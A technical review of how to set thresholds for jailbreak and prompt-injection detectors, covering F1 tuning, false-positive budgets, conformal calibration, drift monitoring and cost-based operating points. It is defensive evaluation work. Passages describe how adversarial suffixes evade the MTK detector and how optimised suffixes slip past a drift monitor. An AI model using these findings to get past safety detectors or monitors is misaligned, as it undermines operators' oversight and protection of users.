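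One threshold for all datasets gives more realistic results than 16 separate ones, because an operator would not know which dataset a new prompt resembles. Tuning separately could inflate a detector's scores. On BIPIA, a set of 125 prompts about instructions planted in documents, the shared threshold was too strict, and Gate's F1 was 80.2%. With a threshold tuned on that dataset to give no false alarms, it was 91.9%.

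### Are Gate's thresholds stable?

Before applying the cap, Goehausen and Sousa ran the ordinary procedure with five folds. In each round, they set aside 15% of the training data to choose the threshold with the highest F1, then applied that threshold to the test fold.

| Fold | Threshold | F1 on the test fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 98.61% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 98.68% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.48% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 98.64% |
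| 4 | 0.55 | 98.60% |

The F1 scores are very close, with a range of 0.2 points, but the thresholds are not tightly clustered. They run from 0.20 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The paper nevertheless describes them as tightly clustered around the median of 0.50 and takes this as a sign that no information leaked from the test folds.

The likely explanation is that F1 hardly changes between thresholds of 0.20 and 0.65, so small differences in the data decide which threshold gives the highest F1. The half-F1 rule supports this. Gate's scores are well calibrated overall, and half of its 98.7% F1 is 0.49, close to the median. With perfectly calibrated scores, no threshold above 0.5 can be the best in the long run, so the 0.55 and 0.65 must come from chance or remaining calibration errors.

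Thresholds with similar F1 scores can have different false-positive rates (FPRs). The uncapped threshold produces about 137 false alarms and misses about 97 of roughly 8,850 attacks. If a higher threshold removed 68 of the false alarms but missed 68 more attacks, the FPR would halve from 4.2% to 2.1%, and F1 would still be 98.7%. The fold results list F1 but not FPR, so they don't show whether users would see similar false-alarm rates at all five thresholds.

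The folds support the claim that Gate's F1 doesn't depend on finding exactly the right threshold. They don't establish that 0.50 is a reliable setting for an operator who cares about false alarms, and they don't rule out leaks, since a detector that had seen its test prompts would also have steady F1 scores. Fomin likewise reports that the best thresholds for probes vary widely between folds. In that study, raising a fixed threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the FPR from 6.8% to 3.7% and the share of jailbreaks caught from 71.2% to 59.5%.

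The version of Gate that customers use has had further training on internal data. Its scores may be distributed differently, so the published threshold would need checking before anyone relied on it.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

When two detectors are each set to the threshold that maximises their F1, they may differ in both TPR and FPR, which makes it hard to tell whether one is better or just stricter. Comparing them at matched FPR means adjusting one detector's threshold until both flag the same share of benign prompts, then comparing how many attacks each catches. On the same data, F1 then ranks them the same way as TPR, because both raise the same number of false alarms.

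Fomin tested a language model as a judge, using four versions of the judge prompt. With these, the model caught between 11% and 93% of the planted instructions in a test set. The version that caught the most also flagged 18.9% of benign prompts, compared with 1.4% for the version that caught the fewest. Comparing a probe with only one version could have made the probe look much better or much worse. The best version that Fomin considered usable had an FPR of 3.5% and caught 46.0% of the attacks. At the same FPR, the probe caught 68.2%.

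Goehausen and Sousa compare Gate with published results for other detectors by adjusting Gate's threshold to match the other detector's FPR on a dataset, where that FPR is known. On deepset, a collection of prompt injections, Gate has an F1 of 88.7% and the commercial detector Lakera Guard has 82.3%, both at an FPR of 0.7%. On ILION-Bench, a set of role-playing scenarios, Gate has an F1 of 83.9% and Lakera Guard has 80.9%, both at an FPR of 29.5%, which is too high for most uses.

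Of the seven comparisons with Lakera Guard, only these two match the FPR. Goehausen and Sousa mark the other five as exceptions in their results. Two of the five use datasets with only benign prompts, where the FPR is the result. In the other three, Lakera Guard's FPR is unknown, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's to 1%. One of those three has the largest gap, 99.5% to 69.3%, but Lakera Guard may have been running at a much lower FPR than Gate.

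They also acknowledge that they set each matched threshold on the same prompts they used to compute F1, which slightly overstates Gate's results. The other detectors' published figures do not benefit from this step. Resampling the prompts shows how uncertain the scores are but does not remove the bias, because the threshold and the score still come from the same prompts.

For detectors other than Lakera Guard, the results table gives at most one figure at matched FPR per dataset, and only where matching improves Gate's score. The notes to the table include this rule, but the reader sees no case where matching lowers Gate's score. A fairer table would include all the matched figures, with the threshold set on one half of each dataset and F1 computed on the other. For a dataset as small as BIPIA, each half would have about 60 prompts, too few to match a low FPR precisely.

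## Setting the threshold by a false-positive budget

An operator can set a threshold without using F1 by choosing a false-positive budget, which is the share of benign prompts the detector may flag. The operator then uses only benign prompts to find the threshold at which the detector flags that share.

### The procedure

1. Collect benign prompts that resemble the traffic the detector will see, leaving out any it has trained on. These form the calibration set.
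2. Score them all and sort the scores.
3. For a budget of α, set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile, which is the score that a share α of the benign prompts reach or exceed. With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 5%, this is the 50th-highest score.
4. Apply the threshold to other benign prompts and count the share it flags. This is the realised FPR.
5. Apply it to attacks and calculate the TPR for each attack family, meaning each group of prompts made by the same method.

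Step 4 needs separate prompts because the threshold, by construction, flags a share α of the calibration set. Step 5 treats each family separately because a detector can have a good average and still miss one family completely, and attackers can choose that family.

The detector also has to produce scores with many different values. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, compares detectors at a 5% false-refusal rate, but could not do this for a detector built on GPT-4.1 because it returned only a verdict.

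### How many benign prompts a budget requires

With 200 calibration prompts, a 5% false-positive budget allows ten prompts to score at or above the threshold, and a 1% budget allows two. A 0.1% budget, which Anthropic uses for its classifiers, allows only 0.2, so the threshold would have to be above the highest score. How far above cannot be determined from the data.

A different 200 prompts from the same source would have produced a different threshold. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives the exact distribution of the resulting FPR. If the threshold is the ℓ-th highest of n benign scores, there are no ties, and new prompts come from the same source, then

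FPR ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

The mean of this distribution is ℓ / (n + 1), and its variance is about α(1 − α) / (n + 2), as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows. For a 5% budget and 200 prompts, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 202), or about 1.5 percentage points. The table gives the range that contains the FPR 95% of the time.

| Calibration prompts | 5% budget | 1% budget | 0.1% budget |
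|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.4% to 8.4% | 0.1% to 2.8% | no threshold |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 0.5% to 1.7% | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.05% to 0.17% |

The relative error is roughly 1/√ℓ, where ℓ is the number of calibration prompts that reach the threshold. It is about 32% with ten such prompts and about 10% with 100. A 0.1% budget therefore needs 50 times as many calibration prompts in total as a 5% budget for the same relative precision.

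*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes 1,000 calibration examples as sufficient for most purposes. That number is reasonable for a 5% budget but leaves a lot of uncertainty at 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* notes that a threshold set for a 1% FPR on 1,600 examples may have an actual FPR above 1.5%. By the formula, this happens about 3% of the time.

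Measuring the realised FPR adds a second sampling error, because the test set is also a sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the combined distribution. With 200 calibration prompts and 500 test prompts, the measured FPR for a 5% budget has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points.

These thresholds meet the budget on average, but an individual threshold exceeds it nearly half the time. An operator who wants more certainty can choose a stricter threshold. With 200 prompts and a 5% budget, using the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth reduces the chance of exceeding the budget to below 3%. With a 1% budget, even using the highest of the 200 scores leaves a 13% chance of exceeding it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes at least 299 prompts for a 1% budget and at least 2,995 for a 0.1% budget.

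### Thresholds set on curated prompts

All of these calculations assume that the calibration prompts and the later traffic come from the same source. Tehabsim and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Their study, published in November 2026, covers four detectors that read a model's internal state:

- MTK compares the prompt with 1,600 stored reference prompts, half benign and half malicious.
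- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which describe how it would change the model's weights in training, with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe learns to separate the benign and malicious prompts in MTK's reference set.

Windowed perplexity served as a baseline. The researchers ran all five detectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B against twelve families of published attacks, including adversarial suffixes, translations into Zulu, role-play templates, requests split into parts, and rewrites by another language model.

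They first set each threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 of the curated Dolly prompts. MTK then flagged about 5% of other Dolly prompts on Llama-2, as intended, but many more of the real users' prompts in ToxicChat. The last two columns of the table show how many attacks each detector caught on Llama-2, first with this threshold and then with one set for a 5% FPR on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat with the Dolly threshold, across four models | Mean TPR on Llama-2, Dolly threshold | Mean TPR on Llama-2, ToxicChat threshold |
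|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

At the Dolly threshold, MTK detects 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 but also flags 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. At a threshold that keeps false positives on real users' prompts close to the 5% budget, it misses more than 40% of attacks.

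Chance does not explain the excess. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with 200 calibration prompts from the right source, the measured FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. The FPR was higher than that in 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. They also set MTK's threshold on ToxicChat subsets as small as the Dolly set, and the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold. The source of the calibration prompts therefore matters, and their number does not account for the gap.

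Dolly prompts score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly, although none of those were used for calibration. On WildChat, the second collection of real conversations, the FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak phrases changed little, so a few mislabelled attacks are not the cause. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat came closer to the target FPR on the other collection, but did not match it exactly.

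### How AUROC can be high while detection is low

With the threshold set on real users' prompts, some attack families still went almost entirely undetected. The clearest case is SAA, the family of suffix attacks mentioned earlier. On Llama-2, MTK caught only 11.4% of these attacks at a realised FPR of 5.4%, despite an AUROC of 0.942. At a slightly lower threshold, MTK caught all of them with an FPR of 7.6%, and false alarms on the 500 benign test prompts rose from 27 to 38.

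AUROC is also the share of benign prompts that an attack outscores on average. SAA attacks outscored an average of 94.2% of benign prompts, but the threshold lay above 94.6% of them. SAA prompts have very similar scores, probably because the released set repeats one harmful request and varies mainly in the suffix. Most of them fell just below the threshold, and a small change brought them all above it. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts had followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a TPR of about 73% at this FPR.

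A result this close to the threshold also depends on which calibration prompts the evaluator drew. With 200 prompts from the right source and a 5% budget, the 95% range for the actual FPR includes both 5.4% and 7.6%. MTK's failure to catch SAA attacks is more stable on Llama-3, where it caught 0.2% of them at an FPR of 3.2% despite an AUROC of 0.918.

Tehabsim and colleagues combined SAA's templates and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests to check that the result did not depend on the one repeated request. MTK caught 11.2% of these prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffixes hide requests that it would otherwise catch. Windowed perplexity could cover this gap, since it caught every prompt in the original SAA set on three of the four models, even at a 1% false-positive budget.

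A tighter budget lowers detection across the board, as the averages over the twelve families on Llama-2 show:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 5% budget | Mean TPR, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.574 | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Windowed perplexity ranks prompts only slightly better than chance, yet at a 1% false-positive budget it catches more attacks than MTK. It gives a few attack families very high scores and misses most of the others, while MTK scores most attacks fairly high but below the top 1% of benign prompts. Across all four models, the highest mean TPR of any internal detector at this budget was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3.

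AUROC is still the better measure of whether a detector ranks attacks above benign prompts. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 on SAA, so it scored those attacks below almost all benign prompts. It would not catch them at any reasonable budget, so an operator needs another detector for that family. MTK on Llama-2 also caught no SAA prompts at a 1% budget, but its AUROC was 0.942, so its scores do contain a useful signal. AUROC also uses every score in the test, so it depends less on the few benign prompts that set a strict threshold.

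### Changing the reference prompts

MTK's scores depend on its reference prompts as well as on the prompt it examines. At each layer of the model, it sorts the references by how close they are to the new prompt and takes the average position of the k nearest benign ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of malicious references that come before the j-th nearest benign one. If k = 3 and the benign references are in positions 1, 3 and 5, then m₁, m₂ and m₃ are 0, 1 and 2, and r is 3. A second program then scores how unusual the sequence of r values is across the layers.

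On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references nearby than ordinary benign prompts did. MTK therefore partly measures how unusual a prompt is, and an attack can be unusual because it looks more harmless than usual.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested the effect of the reference prompts by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious ones. The replacements were either ordinary malicious prompts from the same source as the originals, which served as the control, or prompts that resembled SAA attacks but did not appear in the test set. The researchers reset the threshold for a 5% false-positive budget each time and averaged the results over three reference sets.

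| Model | SAA caught, ordinary replacements | SAA caught, SAA-like replacements | Other families caught, ordinary | Other families caught, SAA-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The SAA-like references closed the gap in SAA detection on Llama-3 and Vicuna but lowered detection of the other eleven attack families by six to seven points. On Mistral, they lowered detection of the other families by 32 points and did not improve SAA detection. On Llama-2, they improved SAA detection without lowering detection of the others. An operator who adds examples of a newly discovered attack therefore has to retest every other family.

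Redrawing the references at random can have a similarly large effect. With the test prompts fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% across draws, while its average AUROC changed little. Among 50 random seeds, the one in MTK's released code had the highest mean AUROC on three models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why MTK's developers chose that seed, but they recommend reporting results over several draws.

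The study's limitations affect how widely its results apply. The four models are small, open and several generations old, and the researchers had to adapt some detectors to models that the detectors' developers had not covered. The attackers used published prompts without adapting them to the detector, so a determined attacker would probably do better. ToxicChat and WildChat only approximate the traffic of any particular service, and WildChat's benign labels come from an automatic process. The results at a 1% FPR rest on 500 benign test prompts, so that rate corresponds to only five prompts, and the realised FPR varied between 0.4% and 2.0%.

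### Other tests on unfamiliar data

The best detector can also change with the test data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (May 2026), Akinrele and Gowda trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on held-out prompts from the same sources and on three unfamiliar test sets. The first combines harmful requests with ordinary instructions. The second pairs prompt injections with "hard negatives", harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The third, Qualifire, is a larger collection of injections and benign prompts.

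The table shows the TPR at a 5% FPR. TF-IDF is a simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained as classifiers. LLM Guard is an existing product that they used unchanged.

| Detector | Familiar sources | Harmful requests | Hard negatives | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
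| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| LLM Guard | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

A different detector performs best on each unfamiliar test set. LLM Guard ranks first on Qualifire but catches almost no attacks on the hard negatives, where the benign prompts contain suspicious words. The ranking also depends on the measure. On the hard negatives, TF-IDF has the best macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign prompts), while DeBERTa has the best TPR. DeBERTa's lead is uncertain because its TPR there had a standard deviation of 37 points across three training runs.

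Akinrele and Gowda calculated these TPRs from the score distribution of each test set, so every detector had a threshold suited to that set. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand and may also miss the FPR target. The study's data for choosing thresholds contained only 41 benign prompts, too few to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive budget.

The FPR at a fixed threshold can vary widely between datasets. In an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Fomin tested probes on held-out datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B and a threshold of 0.5, the FPR was 0.4% on Dolly, 2.0% on OpenOrca, 4.9% on softAge, 7.6% on a set of highly rated prompts, and 17.4% on Enron emails. Dolly was again the easiest benign dataset, and an operator who checked only Dolly would expect one false alarm in 250 prompts but get about one in six on the emails.

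Detection varied just as much within one type of attack. The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Results also differed between models. On InjecAgent, a set of injections aimed at software agents, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

One likely reason is that a probe can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Several of Fomin's datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so recognising the dataset reveals the label. A classifier trained on the model's internal features identified the dataset 96.6% of the time. Seven standard methods for reducing dependence on the dataset did not close the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. Leaving whole datasets out of training reveals the problem, but the result still depends on which datasets the evaluator includes, and it does not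 measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

How the probe compared with other detectors also depended on the budget. At an FPR of 3.0%, it caught 55.6% of jailbreaks, while Llama Guard caught 28.9%. At 0.4%, it caught 20.4%, while Prompt-Guard-2 caught 48.5%. Fomin found that three existing guardrails, at their usual settings, detected only 7% to 37% of indirect attacks, in which the harmful instruction is in material the agent reads.

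### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a group of methods that turn a detector's scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate. For a budget on false alarms, it compares the score of a new prompt with the benign calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the prompt if p ≤ α. Suppose six of 200 calibration prompts score at least as high as the new one. Then p is 7/201, or 3.5%, and the detector flags the prompt with a 5% budget but not with a 1% budget. The smallest possible p with 200 prompts is 0.5%, so a detector with a 0.1% budget would never flag anything.

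*ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to phishing emails, states that the probability of a benign item getting a p of α or less is at most α. This guarantee holds for any score distribution, but it requires the calibration items and the new item to be exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the probabilities. Random draws from the same traffic meet this condition. On emails from the same source, with a 1% target, the conformal threshold stayed within the target, while other ways of calibrating the scores missed it by about 1.2 points on average.

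This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so the sampling error in the table above still applies to any one threshold. It also holds only for benign traffic as a whole, so the FPR can be much higher for some groups of users.

A conformal threshold would not have fixed the problem with Dolly. With 200 prompts and a 5% budget, it is the tenth-highest score, which is almost the same as the ordinary quantile. *CyberCane* (2026), another study of phishing detection, shows how far FPRs can exceed the budget when the source changes. It set thresholds for a 1% FPR on older email collections and applied them to emails from 2025. Three trained classifiers flagged 20% to 23% of the legitimate emails. Even thresholds that allowed no false alarms on the older data led to FPRs of 9% to 14%. On emails from a single collection, all the methods stayed close to the budget.

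If the new traffic differs from the calibration set in a known way, an operator can reweight the calibration prompts. Suppose 50% of the calibration prompts are about programming, compared with 80% of the new traffic. Each programming prompt then gets a weight of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each of the others gets 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. The operator then sets the threshold at the score that a weighted share α of the prompts reach or exceed. This works if prompts of each kind have the same score distribution as before.

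In practice, the operator has to estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, trained a second classifier to tell old prompts from new ones using their embeddings, which are lists of 768 to 4,096 numbers. With only a few hundred prompts, this classifier could separate old from new perfectly for three of the four safety classifiers in the study. Every calibration prompt then got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting, and the program gave no warning.

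Shortening each embedding to 32 numbers restored useful weights for two of those classifiers on one type of shift. The method returns a set of possible labels for each prompt, and the set should contain the true label 90% of the time. The share of sets that did so rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. However, all the calibration prompts were benign and all the new ones were harmful, so this test does not show whether reweighting keeps false positives within a budget.

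### Monitoring for drift after launch

An operator can watch the distribution of a detector's scores for signs that traffic has changed. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of the reference scores lie below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest ones do, the gap at that point is 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest gap exceeds a limit set using streams of unchanged benign traffic. It needs no labels, but a change in scores doesn't necessarily mean that the detector has become less accurate.

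Leong tested the monitor on 800 simulated streams, combining four safety classifiers with five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from a different source. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800. In 86.8% of them, the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

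Real drift is usually harder to detect than the changes in these streams, which switched at once from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a test with one classifier, reworded harmful prompts gradually rose to 15% of the traffic, and the monitor detected between 33% and 57% of the changes, depending on how Leong set the limit. When their share rose to 30%, the monitor detected all of the changes.

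The monitor also fails when an attack makes the detector score harmful prompts as safe. Leong streamed 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to lower one classifier's scores. Their scores resembled those of benign traffic, and the monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.

A monitor, like a detector, needs representative calibration data. When Leong replaced the uniform benign stream with a mixture of ordinary questions, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the share of unchanged streams that set off an alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit on the mixed traffic reduced that share to 2.6%.

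A cumulative sum, the rule used by CPD Online, may be better at finding small, lasting changes. In a simulation where harmful prompts made up only 4% of traffic, it could detect them after about 930 prompts. But its false-alarm rate on mixed benign traffic is unclear. It raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

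The study dates from June 2026, and a later version makes nineteen corrections to the previous one. One fixes a programming error that inflated the KS statistic when many scores were tied, which often happens near zero. Leong reran all 800 streams in October, and the main detection rate barely changed, going from 86.6% to 86.8%.

The comparisons between monitors changed much more. The earlier version reported that a "betting test", which accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected weak shifts better than the KS monitor. But the betting test used 500 reference scores and the KS monitor only 100. With the same 500, the KS monitor detected as many shifts and was faster, taking about 72 prompts instead of 123 when harmful prompts made up 30% of traffic. Leong withdrew the claim. An earlier table also listed detection rates of only 3% to 47% for the KS monitor when harmful prompts made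 up 15% to 30% of traffic. Leong could not reproduce those figures and replaced them with the higher ones above.

After an alarm, the most direct remedy is to collect new benign prompts and reset the threshold. Recent traffic will contain some attacks, and leaving them in the calibration set makes the threshold too high. Suppose 10,000 recent prompts include 50 attacks that score higher than all the benign prompts. A threshold set to flag 1% of the prompts flags the top 100, of which only 50 are benign. The actual FPR is then about 0.5%, and the detector misses attacks it could have caught within the 1% budget.

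Retraining the detector also makes the old threshold invalid, because the new version may score the same prompts differently. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes converting each version's scores to a scale on which every value corresponds to a fixed FPR, so that operators can keep their threshold when the detector changes. On one held-out sample, the realised FPR was within 2.3% (relative) of the target for budgets from 10% down to 0.1%, and within 7.2% at 0.01%. By the 1/√ℓ rule, keeping the typical sampling error that small at 0.1% and 0.01% would take about two million benign items.

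## Judging an operating point by what its errors cost

Whether an FPR of 1% is acceptable depends on how many prompts a service receives and what share of them are attacks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day. At its best F1 on LLaMA-2-7B, CPD Online had a TPR of about 0.85 and an FPR of about 0.22. A stricter operating point might have a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.01, close to the best average TPR that Tehabsim and colleagues found for any model-internal detector with FPR limited to 1%.

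| Share of attacks | TPR / FPR | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.85 / 0.22 | 850 | 219,780 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.40 / 0.01 | 400 | 9,990 | 3.9% |
| 4% | 0.85 / 0.22 | 34,000 | 211,200 | 13.9% |
| 4% | 0.40 / 0.01 | 16,000 | 9,600 | 62.5% |

On the balanced benchmark, the looser operating point had a precision of 79%. The error rates are the same here, but benign prompts now outnumber attacks by 999 to 1 or 24 to 1. The relationship is simplest in odds:

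odds that an alarm is real = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

Here π is the prevalence. An alarm from the looser setting multiplies the odds of an attack by about 4, and one from the stricter setting multiplies them by 40. For half of the alarms to be real at a prevalence of 0.1%, the TPR would have to be 999 times the FPR, so a detector that catches 40% of attacks would need an FPR of 0.04%.

### How common are attacks?

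Few operators know the prevalence of attacks in their traffic, and published figures often measure something else. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the share of attacks in their simulated stream at 4.2% because, by their account, 3% to 10% of the inputs in large deployment logs are toxic or unsafe. They cite *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which ran two toxicity classifiers on its user turns. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of the turns, and both flagged 3.73%. But 88.51% of the turns flagged by one classifier, OpenAI's moderation tool, were sexual, and a user can ask for sexual content without a jailbreak.

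In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled about 10,000 prompts from a public chatbot demo for toxicity and jailbreaking separately, and found that 7.10% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts and found 9,845 uses, or roughly 0.4% of all turns. The true share of jailbreaks is probably higher, because the search covered only those seven prompts. But several of the seven are for producing erotica, and an operator worried about weapons would not count those as attacks.

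Prevalence also differs between services. The moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, whose users needed no account, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, another collection of chatbot conversations.

An operator can't easily estimate prevalence from the number of alarms. With a TPR of 0.40 and an FPR of 0.01, the share of prompts flagged rises from 1.000% with no jailbreaks to 1.039% at a prevalence of 0.1%. Setting the threshold on 10,000 benign prompts still leaves the FPR uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points in either direction, five times that difference.

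Precision is easier to measure. If reviewers check 500 randomly chosen alarms and find 20 attacks, the precision is about 4%, whatever the prevalence. They would have to search the unflagged traffic to learn anything about missed attacks.

### The expected-cost rule

To choose between operating points, an operator needs to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. If a missed attack costs C_FN and a false alarm costs C_FP, the expected cost per prompt is

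π · (1 − TPR) · C_FN + (1 − π) · FPR · C_FP

Lowering the threshold a little raises the TPR by ΔTPR and the FPR by ΔFPR. The extra catches save π · ΔTPR · C_FN, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − π) · ΔFPR · C_FP. Lowering it is therefore worthwhile as long as

ΔTPR / ΔFPR > (1 − π) · C_FP / (π · C_FN)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every threshold. The curve is normally steep at strict thresholds and flattens as the threshold falls, so the lowest-cost operating point is where its slope equals the right side. Provost and Fawcett use this rule in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* to compare classifiers when costs and prevalence may change. A measured curve has steps, so an evaluator calculates the cost at every threshold and chooses the threshold with the lowest cost.

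If the curve is never steep enough, the best choice is to raise no alarms. An operating point is better than having no detector only if it produces fewer than C_FN / C_FP false alarms per caught attack. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the stricter operating point in the table above produces 25, so it is worth using only if a missed attack is more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm.

### The rule applied to two services

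Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for benign prompts, and mean 2.02 and standard deviation 1.2 for attacks. This detector has an AUROC of 0.90, and its ROC curve passes through both operating points in the table above.

Two services use the detector to refuse prompts. The first is a general chatbot where 0.1% of prompts are attacks and a missed attack is as bad as ten wrongly refused prompts. The required slope is 999 / 10, or about 100. The second guards against catastrophic misuse, such as help with weapons. There, 0.01% of prompts are attacks, but a missed attack is as bad as 5,000 wrong refusals, so the required slope is 9,999 / 5,000, or about 2. The harms below are per million prompts, measured in wrong refusals.

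| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Cost to the chatbot | Cost to the misuse service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0% | 0% | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Cheapest for the chatbot | 15% | 0.055% | 9,050 | 425,000 |
| FPR of 1% | 40% | 1% | 15,990 | 310,000 |
| Cheapest for the misuse service | 69% | 7.8% | 81,400 | 232,000 |
| Highest F1 on balanced data | 84% | 21% | 210,000 | 287,000 |

The threshold with the highest F1 on balanced data flags too many benign inputs for both services. Its FPR is almost 400 times the optimum for the chatbot and nearly three times the optimum for the misuse service. For the chatbot, its errors cost 21 times as much as having no detector.

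Maximising F1 at the real prevalence doesn't reliably minimise cost. For the chatbot it gives an FPR of 0.058%, almost exactly the lowest-cost setting, but only because the half-F1 rule happens to weight a miss about ten times as heavily as a false alarm at this prevalence. For the misuse service, the rule weights a miss only 25 times as heavily, so the detector would catch 7% of attacks instead of 69%, at a cost of 466,000.

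Attacks can be so rare that even severe harm doesn't justify a loose threshold. If only one prompt in a million were a catastrophic attack, the second service's slope would be 200, and its best threshold would be stricter than the chatbot's.

The formula also assigns the same cost to every false alarm, however many there are. A service that refused 78,000 harmless prompts per million would probably lose many of its users, so the table would understate its cost. The misuse service has good reason to look for a less disruptive response than refusal.

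### When nobody can estimate the cost of a miss

If an operator has only a rough idea of the costs, Provost and Fawcett suggest working with a range of slopes. In one of their examples, benign cases outnumber positive ones five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20, and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slope is then between 0.2 and 0.5, and the same classifier is best throughout that range.

Prevalence and the relative harm of errors are often less certain in jailbreak detection. If the prevalence of jailbreaks on the chatbot could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.3%, and a miss could be as bad as 3 to 30 false alarms, the slope could be anywhere from 11 to 1,111. The best FPR would then be between 0.001% and 1.1%, a range so wide that it barely narrows the choice of operating point.

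The calculation can also be reversed to find how many false alarms a threshold treats as equal to one missed attack. At an FPR of 1%, the invented detector's curve has a slope of about 12. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, choosing that threshold means treating one missed attack as being as bad as about 83 wrongly flagged prompts. The people responsible for the service may be able to judge whether 83 is far too high or too low, even if they could not have come up with a number themselves.

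Choosing the weights in a score also means judging how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which presents the French organisation CeSIA's benchmark of commercial detectors, gives half the weight to the FPR and a quarter each to the detection of plain harmful requests and of jailbreaks. One point of FPR counts as much as one point of average detection. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, this makes a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chooses thresholds by a weighted sum of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary prompts.

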